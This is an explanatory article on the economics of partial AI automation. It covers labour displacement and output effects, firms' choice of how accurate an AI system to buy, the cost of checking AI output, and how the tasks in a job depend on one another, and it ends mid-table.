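# How firms use AI to replace part of human work: partial substitution, capital and reorganisation

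## When replacing part of the work raises or lowers the demand for labour

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work that most firms using it used to pay people to do. These firms give certain tasks to software, often a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to converse and to write text and computer code), and keep people for the rest. They also change what they spend on equipment, software, training and procedures so that people and software can work together. Some firms then employ fewer people, while others employ more. Economists saw the same pattern with power looms, cash machines and industrial robots, and most of the theory they apply to AI comes from those cases.

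Whether demand for labour rises or falls depends on how much labour the software saves on each unit, and on how many more units the firm can sell once they cost less. The extra sales matter just as much as the labour saved, although public argument about AI and jobs is mostly about the labour saved.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Customer-service agents at an online furniture shop answer questions about late parcels, issue refunds, write up each case, calm customers whose sofas arrived with a leg missing, and warn the purchasing team when one model keeps arriving that way. Each of these is a task, meaning a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and the agent's job is a bundle of such tasks. Firms hire people for whole jobs but automate individual tasks, and much of the confusion about AI and employment comes from treating jobs and tasks as the same thing.

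A claim that AI "can do" customer service is usually about exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or seems to do already. The score is the same for every firm that employs service agents, whether or not it has bought a chatbot. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) criticise this in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* and instead track adoption through firms' payments to AI vendors. They cite one count in which AI could in theory handle 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, while usage records for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, showed meaningful activity in only 33%. Exposure indices also disagree, with computer programmers in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. Lee (2026), in *Position*, attributes the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for to factors including costs, missing data, managers' beliefs and workers'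 acceptance. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of a task and a change in employment as separate stages, and evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the next.

### Replacing the task and keeping the worker

AI is a substitute for a kind of labour if cheaper AI lowers the firm's demand for that labour, and a complement if cheaper AI raises it. The same chatbot can substitute for a human agent in one part of the job and make the agent more valuable in another.

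Within a single task, people and machines compete, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper, though it often automates only part of the task. Different tasks, however, can depend on one another. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assembly line, where welding the chassis doesn't install the brakes and a finished car needs both. At the furniture shop, orders lead to both parcel questions and disputes over sofas. A chatbot that answers the parcel questions makes orders cheaper to serve. If the shop then cuts its prices and sells more furniture, there are more disputes to settle. Demand for agents who are good at disputes can therefore rise even though a machine took over half of their former work. How much it rises depends on how much the tasks in the job rely on one another.

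The effect on labour demand also depends on how evenly the technology affects the tasks in a job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that files expense reports. The chatbot affects every task an agent performs, so even a mediocre one reduces the demand for agents. The expense system affects one task and frees the employee's time for others. In their model, demand for an occupation falls when the average exposure of its tasks is higher and, for a given average, rises when exposure is more uneven across tasks.

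They tested this on résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023, scoring how closely the AI applications at each firm resembled the tasks of each occupation there. Because firms choose where to use AI, they also predicted each firm's adoption from its hiring networks. In their preferred estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, and the same rise in unevenness increased it by about 8%. These estimates show which occupations gain or lose share within a firm, but not whether the firm grows. The data end just as generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) was arriving. Still, the results are direct evidence that software can replace labour in a task without a matching loss for the person who did it.

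### Where the task approach comes from

Older models of technology treated labour as a single input that technology made more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, trace the alternative to a 1998 model by Zeira, in which an economy produces many goods and grows by shifting the production of some of them from labour to capital. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane applied the idea to computers. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, those that a programmer can write down as explicit steps, and complement people in problem-solving and complex communication. Language models have blurred that boundary because they draft, code and summarise without anyone writing down the steps.

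Acemoglu and Restrepo added new tasks to the model in 2018. A year later Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out the accounting that most later work uses. It has three parts:

- The displacement effect is the fall in labour needed per unit of output when a machine takes over work.
- The output effect, which they call the productivity effect, is the rise in labour demand that follows when lower costs let the firm produce and sell more.
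- The new-task effect, in their vocabulary "reinstatement", is the demand for people to do work that did not exist before.

Automation by itself affects the demand for labour in only two ways. It displaces workers, which lowers demand, and it increases output, which raises demand, but the increase is not guaranteed to outweigh the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, which work just well enough to displace people but do not cut costs much. One of their examples is automated customer service. The category still applies, but the example may be out of date, because they were writing in 2019, before chatbots built on modern language models.

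Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of these forces in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. They did not observe these effects directly, but inferred them from changes in each industry's labour share (the part of its income that goes to workers) that factor prices could not explain. They counted unexplained falls as automation and unexplained rises as new tasks. Because the slowdown in new tasks depends on this interpretation, it is reasonable to be less confident in it than in the theory.

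Cash machines are the standard example of how displacement and higher output push the demand for labour in opposite directions. According to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), US banks went from roughly 100,000 cash machines in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet they employed about 550,000 tellers in 2010, up from 500,000 in 1980. Between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but branches had become cheaper to run and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%, which nearly offset the loss. Deregulation also helped banks open those branches, so the machines were not the only cause, and tellers still fell as a share of the workforce. Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

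### A formula for the firm's demand for labour

It is possible to be more exact about when output beats displacement. Suppose the furniture shop hands its customer service to a contractor, a firm that sells nothing else and charges a price per resolved case. The contractor adopts AI for part of the work. Its employment afterwards, L1, relative to its employment before, L0, is

**L1/L0 = (1 − d) × [1 − s·d·(1 − c)]^(−η)**

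where

- d is the share of labour time that AI saves on each case, after allowing for the time people spend checking it;
- s is labour's share of the cost of a case;
- c is what the contractor pays for AI per dollar of labour saved;
- η (eta) is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a case costs one dollar before adoption, of which s goes on labour. AI removes a fraction d of the labour, saving s·d dollars, and costs c for each dollar saved, so the cost of a case falls by s·d·(1 − c) to 1 − s·d·(1 − c). The contractor lowers its price in the same proportion, and customers buy more, which multiplies the number of cases by [1 − s·d·(1 − c)]^(−η). Each case now takes (1 − d) times as much labour as before. Multiplying labour per case by the number of cases gives the formula, with displacement in the first factor and the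 output effect in the second.

This assumes that the contractor passes the whole saving on in its price and uses the same amount of everything else per case, such as office space and phone lines. It also assumes that wages don't change and that η is constant over the range of the price cut.

In an illustrative example, AI saves a fifth of labour time (d = 0.2), labour is 60% of cost (s = 0.6), and AI costs ten cents per dollar of labour saved (c = 0.1). The price falls by 10.8%. Since each case needs 20% less labour, the contractor must sell 25% more cases to keep everyone busy. With η = 1, it sells 12% more, and employment falls by about 10%. With η = 2.5, it sells 33% more, and employment rises by about 6.5%. Employment stays the same when η is about 1.95.

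Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simpler version in which labour is the only cost and the new technology is free. Employment is then demand divided by output per worker, L = D(p)/A, and the break-even elasticity is 1. Economists often quote that threshold, but it is too low for most firms. Labour is only part of their costs, so a given saving in labour lowers the price by less, and demand has to respond more strongly to price to keep employment from falling. The table shows how much the threshold can change.

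| Case | Price change | Employment at η = 1 | Employment at η = 2.5 | Break-even η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (d = 0.2, s = 0.6, c = 0.1) | −10.8% | −10.3% | +6.5% | 1.95 |
| Expensive AI (c = 0.9) | −1.2% | −19.0% | −17.5% | 18.5 |
| Small labour share (s = 0.3) | −5.4% | −15.4% | −8.1% | 4.02 |
| Half the labour saved (d = 0.5) | −27.0% | −31.5% | +9.8% | 2.20 |
| Most of the labour saved (d = 0.8) | −43.2% | −64.8% | −17.7% | 2.85 |

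Expensive AI is an example of a so-so technology. It saves the contractor a little money, which is a reason to adopt it, but the price barely moves and nearly all the displaced labour stays displaced. The last two rows show that, at η = 2.5, saving half the labour adds more jobs than saving a fifth of it, while saving four-fifths reduces employment. Rising employment under light automation is therefore a poor guide to the effect of heavier automation in the same business.

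The small-labour-share row also applies to a contractor that keeps half its saving as profit, because its price then falls by the same 5.4%. The direct evidence here on whether firms pass savings on comes from robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French exporters that bought industrial robots cut their export prices by an estimated 1% to 5.7% relative to other exporters, though only some of those estimates are clearly different from zero.

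The effect on agents' jobs also depends on whether their employer sells customer service itself or a product that includes it. Had the furniture shop kept its service department, the agents' wages might have been 3% of the cost of a delivered sofa. The same AI would then lower the price of a sofa by about half a percent, and the elasticity of demand would have to be implausibly high, above 40, to restore the lost agent hours. At η = 2.5, the department would shrink by about 19%, while extra orders would raise demand for the shop's warehouse and sales staff by a little over 1%. The output effect would therefore mostly benefit workers outside the service department. The shop could instead spend the saving on better service, such as longer hours or phone support it never offered, which might preserve more agents' jobs than cheaper sofas would.

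η can also change over time for the same product. Bessen reports that output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so mills hired more workers. The US broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, with trade also important later on. He argues that early price cuts reached people who could barely afford cloth, while later ones reached people who already had plenty. Cheaper customer service could raise or lower the demand for labour. Few people want to phone a sofa company more often, but many firms offer less support than their customers would use.

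*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a richer model, which simulates a labour market where firms hire and dismiss both people and AI workers. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at a demand elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4, and by 0.3 points at 8, the last of which is hard to distinguish statistically from zero. Across these cases AI ended up doing about a third of the work, yet its effect on unemployment varied widely. The exact figures depend on the simulation's settings and should not be applied elsewhere.

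### Why a growing firm can sit in a shrinking industry

A contractor that cuts its price by 10.8% wins some extra business from its existing clients. It also takes clients from other contractors, which often brings in much more business. A single firm therefore faces a higher η than its industry does. When every contractor adopts the same AI and makes the same cut, none gains a price advantage, and new business comes only from any increase in total demand for customer service at the lower price.

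If the elasticity of demand is 2.5 for one small contractor and 1 for the industry, a contractor that adopts the software alone increases its employment by 6.5%. If all contractors adopt the same software and make the same savings, employment at each falls by about 10%. Researchers usually have to study industries where only some firms have adopted. If the adopters account for a tenth of the industry's sales, and clients switch between all contractors equally readily, employment rises by about 4.5% at the adopters, falls by about 1.8% at their rivals and falls by about 1.2% across the industry. An economist who compared adopters with non-adopters would measure a 6.5% gain in employment, even though the industry had lost jobs.

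In French manufacturing, robot adoption was associated with more work at the firms that adopted and less at their competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues identified 598 firms, out of 55,390, that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. These were large firms that accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew 10.9% more at adopters than at otherwise similar firms, but a ten-percentage-point increase in adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in its own hours. Combining these effects, the study estimated that the average level of adoption in the sample was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment, with a 0.7% gain at adopters and a 3.9% loss at other firms. The other specifications also showed a fall, ranging from 1.2% to 4.1%. These estimates exclude any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries, and firms with better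 prospects may have been more likely to buy robots.

Their accompanying model shows that employment can grow at firms that automate while falling across the industry. A firm that automates gains employment relative to its rivals if machines are sufficiently cheaper than labour and customers switch easily between firms. Industry employment depends on the same cost advantage and on how readily the supply of machines expands, but not on customers' willingness to switch. With an illustrative labour share of 60%, an elasticity of 5 between firms and an elasticity of 0.5 in the supply of machines, employment grows at the adopters and falls in the industry whenever labour costs between about 1.5 and 3 times as much as the machine for the same work.

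Robots differ from chatbots, and no study has yet repeated the French analysis for AI with comparable data on rivals, but the warning still applies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms that adopted AI coding assistants, acknowledges that adopters may expand at competitors' expense and that market-wide effects could be more negative than its own estimates. It also notes that the effects could be less negative, because programmers whom the large adopters don't hire may find work at smaller employers. Kharazian and colleagues compare headcount at adopters with headcount at firms that adopt later. If the later adopters lost customers in the meantime, part of any measured gain reflects those losses.

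### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the contractor sells the same thing before and after adopting AI, but real firms often change what they sell. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* cites earlier findings that firms investing in AI can increase product innovation, sales and employment. A contractor whose software translates well might start selling support in new languages. This would bring in more customers at any given price, so employment could rise even with a low η. Better quality also raises demand, as Bessen notes of customisation and faster delivery. Worse quality lowers it, so a chatbot that drives clients away costs the firm revenue as well as the subscription fee.

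Replacing part of the work can also create new tasks. Someone has to write a chatbot's instructions, review its conversations and deal with refunds it wrongly promised. Bank tellers who no longer had to count cash began selling credit cards and loans. *Tasks at work*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, estimates the effects of new tasks and automation on 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. A group that gained 10% more tasks through new kinds of work worked 26% more hours per person, and its relative wage rose by 8.5%. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation worked 8.2% fewer hours per person, and its relative wage fell by 12%. These estimates compare groups, so they cannot show how pay changed overall, and almost all of the period came before modern AI.

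They do show that part of the adjustment comes through wages, which the formula holds constant. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which tasks AI takes over. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that if AI takes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify, and pay tends to rise. If AI supplies the expertise, so that a newcomer with a good AI assistant can settle a dispute over a sofa as well as a veteran, more people qualify and pay tends to fall.

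Falling pay then weakens the case for automating, because c is the cost of AI per dollar of labour saved. If the contractor's AI costs ten cents per dollar saved, a 10% pay cut among its agents raises that to about eleven cents, and automating is still worthwhile. If the AI costs ninety cents, the same cut raises that to a dollar, and automating no longer saves money.

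## Why firms often automate only part of a task

The contractor's formula treated d, the share of labour time that AI saves, as fixed, but firms can partly choose it. A firm can buy software that handles the simple cases and leaves the rest to its staff, or spend more on software that makes fewer mistakes and needs less help. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a choice of how accurate the AI should be. It argues that firms will often choose an AI that still needs people, because the last few points of accuracy cost more than the labour they save.

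That argument is strong for a firm that has to build its own AI but weaker for one that rents a general-purpose model, and falling prices are weakening it further. For a firm that rents, the better reasons to keep people are the time it takes to check the software's work and the damage from mistakes that nobody catches.

### The firm's choice

Customers of the furniture shop send in photographs of damaged sofas. Staff look at each photograph and decide what is wrong. They then phone the customer, arrange a repair or refund, and write up the claim. Suppose software can judge the photographs but can't do the rest. If the shop runs the software at accuracy a, its yearly cost of handling claims is

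**C(a) = [δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)]·w·τ·Y + κ(a, Y)**

where

- a is the accuracy of the AI system the firm chooses;
- δ (delta) is the share of the task's labour time that AI could technically take over, here the time spent judging photographs;
- r(a) is the share of that time the AI actually saves at accuracy a;
- w is the hourly wage;
- τ (tau) is the labour time per decision without AI;
- Y is the number of decisions in the year, so that w·τ·Y is what the task would cost with no AI at all;
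- κ (kappa) is the cost of building and running an AI system of accuracy a for Y decisions.

The first part of the formula is the wage bill. Staff still do all the work that AI can't do, which takes 1 − δ of the original time, plus any photograph work the AI leaves unfinished. The expression in square brackets simplifies to 1 − δ·r(a), so δ·r(a) replaces the d in the contractor's formula. The firm finds the accuracy that minimises C and compares that minimum with w·τ·Y, the cost of employing people alone. If employing people alone is cheaper, it buys no AI.

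Li and colleagues call the case r = 1 "full automation". The term can mislead because it covers only the δ share. For example, a shop that has "fully automated" its photographs still pays people to phone customers.

### How accuracy turns into saved hours

Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to link accuracy to working time. Entropy can be counted in yes-or-no questions. Suppose a sofa can have one of eight kinds of damage, all equally common. Finding the right one takes three questions, each of which halves the list. If the software narrows the eight possibilities to two, a person has only one question left to answer. The software has done two-thirds of the sorting, so r = 2/3.

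In general,

**r(a) = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1**

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the photograph. H_AI is the uncertainty that remains after the software answers. H_req is the uncertainty that remains after a competent employee has finished, and it is above zero because employees make mistakes too. Li and colleagues measure H_AI by the software's cross-entropy loss, a score that is low when the software gives a high probability to the right answer. More accurate software generally has a lower loss, which raises r. When the software does as well as a competent employee, r reaches 1.

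The formula assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they resolve. The evidence for this comes mainly from psychology, starting with experiments by Hick and Hyman in the early 1950s, which found that people take longer to choose as the entropy of the choice rises. That is decent evidence about quick recognition, but it is less convincing for a damage claim, because an employee may have to open and study the photograph again however many possibilities the software has ruled out. The formula also leaves out the time needed to check whether the software ruled out the right ones.

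Firms can also divide the work by case, letting the software settle those where its confidence is high and sending the doubtful ones to people. Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, which found that showing people the AI's predictions on the remaining cases then helps little. People gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI's confidence seemed high.

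### Why the last few points are expensive

The cost of AI, κ, is convex in accuracy, meaning each further improvement costs more than the last. Accuracy depends on the amount of training data, the size of the model and the length of training, and all three have diminishing returns.

Li and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning an image-recognition model, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They tried 80 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of categories, and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the model's loss from inputs such as data and model size. In their fit for a task with two categories, each doubling of training steps removes about a quarter of the loss that comes from too little training. The next doubling adds twice as many steps but removes a quarter of a smaller amount. Doubling the data or model size follows the same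 pattern, though the fraction removed differs.

AI systems replace less labour when a task has more categories. With two categories, a small system replaces 80% of the visual work, and a larger one, with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation, replaces 91%. With 500 categories, the same systems replace 35% and 75%. Spending more on the system therefore automates much more of a complex task, but still leaves a quarter of the work to people.

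Under the entropy formula, each increase of 0.01 in r saves the same number of hours, whether r rises from 0.10 to 0.11 or from 0.94 to 0.95. A firm should therefore keep paying for more accuracy until the next point costs more than the hours it saves are worth.

Suppose the shop spends $100,000 a year on the labour for damage claims and δ = 0.6. Each percentage point of r then saves $600 a year. The shop can choose one of three hypothetical systems, or none.

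| Option | AI cost | Labour cost | Total cost | Total with 10 times the claims | Total with 100 times the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| r = 0.7 | $10,000 | $58,000 | **$68,000** | $590,000 | $5,810,000 |
| r = 0.95 | $40,000 | $43,000 | $83,000 | **$470,000** | $4,340,000 |
| r = 1 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 | $490,000 | **$4,090,000** |

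The first 70 percentage points of automation (r) cost about $143 each, the next 25 cost $1,200 each, and the last five cost $10,000 each. Each point saves $600, so only the first 70 are worth buying. Full automation would cost the shop more than using no AI.

The last two columns hold the AI costs fixed and increase the number of claims. With ten times the claims, each point of r saves $6,000, which justifies the second system but not the third. With a hundred times the claims, each point saves $60,000, and even the last five points are worth automating. A firm should move to the second system when its original wage bill reaches $200,000 and to the third at about $1.7 million. A firm that spends less than about $24,000 on claims should buy nothing. When AI is mostly a fixed cost, the same technology therefore leads to no automation in a small firm, partial automation in a medium one and full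 automation in a very large one.

### What the model implies for the US economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. They studied 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. They surveyed 3,778 people to get the usual error rate for each task and the rate that blind guessing would produce. They call these people domain experts, which is a loose use of the term, because the respondents were adults with at least two years of work experience who signed up in 2023 through Prolific, an online survey platform, and said they knew the task. Each task received about ten answers on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimated how many visual decisions each task contained and how much of it was visual, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

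In the model, if every firm has to develop its own system, it makes financial sense to automate work that receives about 11% of the pay for these visual tasks. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. The other 89% goes to work that AI could technically do but that costs less to leave with people. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, and the 11% comes from a small number of very large firms.

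Engineers' pay explains most of this. The model assumes that each system needs about $3.5 million of engineering over five years, before any data or computing, which works out at roughly $770,000 a year. To recover that alone, a firm would have to replace the equivalent of ten people costing $77,000 each, all on a single task. The engineering figure comes from one IBM project, which built software to forecast time series rather than recognise images. A firm with cheaper engineers or a simpler system could automate much more than the model suggests. The 11% is best read as an estimate for the case where every firm commissions its own system at roughly IBM's costs.

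Much more automation is worthwhile when firms share a system. If one supplier serves all the firms in a narrowly defined industry, the proportion worth automating rises from 11% to 97%. If one system serves the whole economy, it reaches 99.6%, with full automation making up 95.8 percentage points of that. Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide case as an upper limit because it assumes that a visual task is the same wherever people do it and that no firm has to pay to adapt the shared system.

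They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build systems alone, where partial automation makes up more than three-quarters of the total, but not for shared systems, where it almost disappears. The few partly automated systems that remain at industry level do 93% of the visual work on average.

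People would keep most of their work because computer vision can do only a small part of it. Even if firms across the economy shared systems, the work automated would account for less than 4% of all US pay. Airport security screeners are the most affected occupation in the industry-level results. Nearly all of their visual work is worth automating, since it usually means sorting items into a few categories, but it takes up only 24% of their time. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual work that AI could in principle do, but only about 6% of their time is worth automating, and only partially, because telling some 260 species apart is hard.

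The model holds the amount of work fixed, although the output effect would bring the shop more claims and make fuller automation worthwhile. It also counts only saved labour, leaving out the value of settling claims at midnight or spotting damage that staff miss. Both omissions make the model underestimate automation. But it also ignores new tasks and the damage that AI's mistakes might do, both of which favour using people.

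### What renting changes

The firms in this model train their own software. In late 2026 the furniture shop could instead send each photograph to a general-purpose AI model rented from a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The vendor has paid for the training and spreads that cost over all its customers. The shop pays by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and its subscriptions and usage fees become a running cost.

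A firm that rents its AI gains little from being larger. If the AI costs in the table rose in proportion to the number of claims, ten times as many claims would multiply every total cost by ten, and r = 0.7 would remain the cheapest choice at any volume. Small and large firms would have the same cost per claim, and they would automate more only when the price fell or the models improved.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. According to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol costs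 25 times as much, so accuracy at the top of the range is still expensive.

For most office work, either model costs little compared with an employee's wage. Suppose a model has to read 5,000 tokens and write 500 to handle a damage claim. That would cost four cents with Sol and less than a fifth of a cent with Luna, compared with $2.50 for an employee who earns $30 an hour and takes five minutes.

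If every AI cost in the table fell at Roodman's rate, r = 0.95 would become the shop's cheapest option after about three months and r = 1 after about thirteen. The change would probably be slower in a real shop, partly because cheaper tokens don't make each finished task cheaper by the same amount. Agents are programs that call a model many times to finish one task, rereading their own work as they go. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which uses records from a marketplace for AI models, reports that agents sent 79% of the marketplace's tokens by November, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent that called Sol fifty times per claim would cost about $2 per claim before any discount for rereading the same text, close to the employee's $2.50. The same agent would cost eight cents per claim on Luna, if Luna were good enough.

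Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of the cheap models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that many small models learn by imitating larger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. They are more likely to fail on unusual cases, which are the ones that matter for the last few points of r.

The part of κ that pays for people's time won't fall when token prices do, either. Someone has to connect the model to the shop's records, write its instructions and test it. If half of each AI cost in the table were staff time and computing became free, the totals would be $63,000 for r = 0.7, $63,000 for r = 0.95 and $85,000 for r = 1, so full automation would still cost the most of the three.

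Still, the optimal level of automation is rising. Li and colleagues reason that firms will find human-level systems worth building well before better-than-human ones, because further accuracy gets so expensive. Renting a model from a vendor undermines this argument. Vendors improve their models for the whole market, so a shop may get more accuracy than it needs at no extra cost. Where a general model already judges photographs as well as the staff do, the shop doesn't have to pay for the last, most expensive gains in accuracy. The convex-cost argument holds up better for unusual work, such as telling apart 260 species, where a firm or its supplier still has to gather the data.

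### Checking and the cost of mistakes

In the entropy formula, staff do only the work that the software leaves unfinished. In practice, staff often don't know which of the software's answers are wrong, so they may have to check all of them.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of this checking AI tools need. It tested four models in three set-ups on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling account balances. In the simplest set-up, the tool only did the task. It got about 96% of items right but didn't indicate which were doubtful, so a reviewer who wanted to leave no more than 1% wrong had to check everything. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the reviewer needed to check only 49% of items. Having the tool review its own answers as well reduced this to 44%, but the work took 2.3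 times as long as in the simplest set-up. The remaining errors still exceeded the 1% limit in three of twenty tests with citations and confidence, and in four of twenty with self-review.

Firms can easily miss this when they buy. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 handled a case perfectly in a single run, which is what managers see in a demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for daily use, which required at least 99% accuracy, the same answer every time, genuine citations and a useful statement of confidence. These figures are rough, since Ahuja set the pass marks and most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. Results also varied widely by task. Every model extracted the fund terms without error, but one got only 32% of the reconciliation items right.

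Checking the software's judgments lowers r. At r = 1, the software does photograph work that used to cost the shop $60,000. If checking a photograph takes a quarter as long as judging it from scratch, checking them all costs $15,000 and lowers r to 0.75. Checking 49% of them costs about $7,400 and lowers r to 0.88. The shop has to pay for these hours of checking even if the software is free.

Whether a firm should pay people to check the software's work depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a shop uses software to assess 10,000 damage claims a year, the software gets 4% of them wrong, and checking would catch every error for $15,000. Preventing those 400 mistakes is worthwhile if each one costs more than $37.50. Refunding an undamaged sofa costs far more than that, so the shop should keep its checkers. If the software were labelling photographs that nobody will look at again, with the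 same error rate, a mistake would cost almost nothing and the shop could let the software run alone.

The worker who checks the AI's output may not share the firm's interests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to AI, spend effort verifying the result, and redo the task after finding an error. Careful checking is worthwhile for the worker only if their own stake in a correct result, multiplied by their chance of getting it right, exceeds the effort of redoing the work. A shop assistant who loses nothing when a refund goes wrong has little reason to check it carefully, even if the shop loses a sofa. In the model, behaviour hardly changes when the worker can reuse part of the AI's output and redo the task with 80% of the original effort.

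Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. This, they say, is why people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. Their theory has not yet been seriously tested against data, and it probably understates how much the work of checking can be reduced, since citations and confidence ratings halved that work in Ahuja's tests. Using one AI to check another could reduce it further, although Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may miss the same errors.

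Expensive checking may not create jobs for checkers, because firms can also skip it. In the same theory, releasing unverified work becomes profitable for a firm when other people bear most of the harm. A firm has much more reason to pay someone to catch its software's mistakes, or to pay an insurer or vendor to take on the risk, when it must compensate customers for their losses.

### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

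*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* accounts for liability by adding a charge for risk to the cost of every worker and every AI system. For AI, the charge covers unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to reputation, and its size depends on the business. If staff handle the shop's claims for $100,000 and carry $2,000 of risk, software that costs $80,000 and carries $25,000 of risk is the worse choice, because its total cost is $105,000 compared with $102,000 for staff.

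In the model, unlike in Li and colleagues' work, the firm normally gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, AI or staff. This is because the model assumes that doing a fraction of a task costs the same fraction of the total. If AI would do all the claims for $80,000 after allowing for risk, and staff would do them for $100,000, each percentage point of claims moved to the AI saves $200, so the firm moves them all. People and AI share a single task only if their costs are exactly equal or an outside constraint applies, such as a rule that a person must approve every refund. The paper accepts that costs which don't rise in proportion, like those Li and colleagues assume, could also produce a mixture.

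Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one task. Suppose the shop sorts its photographs by difficulty into the three groups from the table. Software handles the easiest 70% for $143 a point, compared with $600 for staff. Software would cost $1,200 a point for the next 25% and $10,000 a point for the hardest 5%, so staff handle both of those groups. If each group counts as a separate task, the shop assigns every task entirely to whichever is cheaper, software or staff, as the substitution model predicts. If all three groups count as one task, the shop has automated part of it, as Li and colleagues predict.

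The two models differ on timing. With proportional costs, a small fall in the price of AI can shift a whole task from workers to software at once, whereas with convex costs the software's share of the task grows as accuracy gets cheaper. Neither paper tests its prediction against records from actual firms. Both also price each task separately, so they leave out how much the value of one task in a job can depend on the others.

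## How the tasks in a job limit what AI can replace

To settle a difficult dispute, an agent at the furniture shop has to gather the delivery records, judge the photographs, negotiate with the customer and write up the settlement. If the records are wrong, even skilful negotiation achieves very little. Two theories from 2026 deal with such links between tasks, one with how tasks share a worker's time and the other with the order of the tasks. Both imply that whether a task is worth automating depends on what the firm does with the rest of the job.

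### When every task has to go well

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so one task done badly spoils the result however well the others are done. A worker has fixed hours and does a task better with more time. Software does a task at a set quality and takes none of the worker's time, so automating one task lets the worker spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

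Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the equations. In a simplified version, where each hour of work adds one unit of quality, the value of the work is

**Q = m^k × [h/(n − k)]^(n − k)**

where

- n is the number of tasks in the job;
- k is the number that software does (when it does all of them, Q is simply m^n);
- h is the worker's time, which the worker divides equally among the remaining tasks;
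- m is the quality of the software's work on each task.

Suppose the agent has four hours for one dispute. Without software, the agent spends an hour on each of the four tasks, and the work is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over one task, the agent can spend 80 minutes on each of the other three, and the work is worth m × (4/3)³, or 2.37m.

| Tasks automated | Value of the work | Next step pays when m exceeds | Value at m = 0.5 | Value at m = 1 | Value at m = 2 |
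|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.37m | 0.59 | **1.19** | 2.37 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 4m² | 1 | 1.00 | **4.00** | 16.00 |
| 3 | 4m³ | 4 | 0.50 | **4.00** | **32.00** |
| 4 | m⁴ | – | 0.06 | 1.00 | 16.00 |

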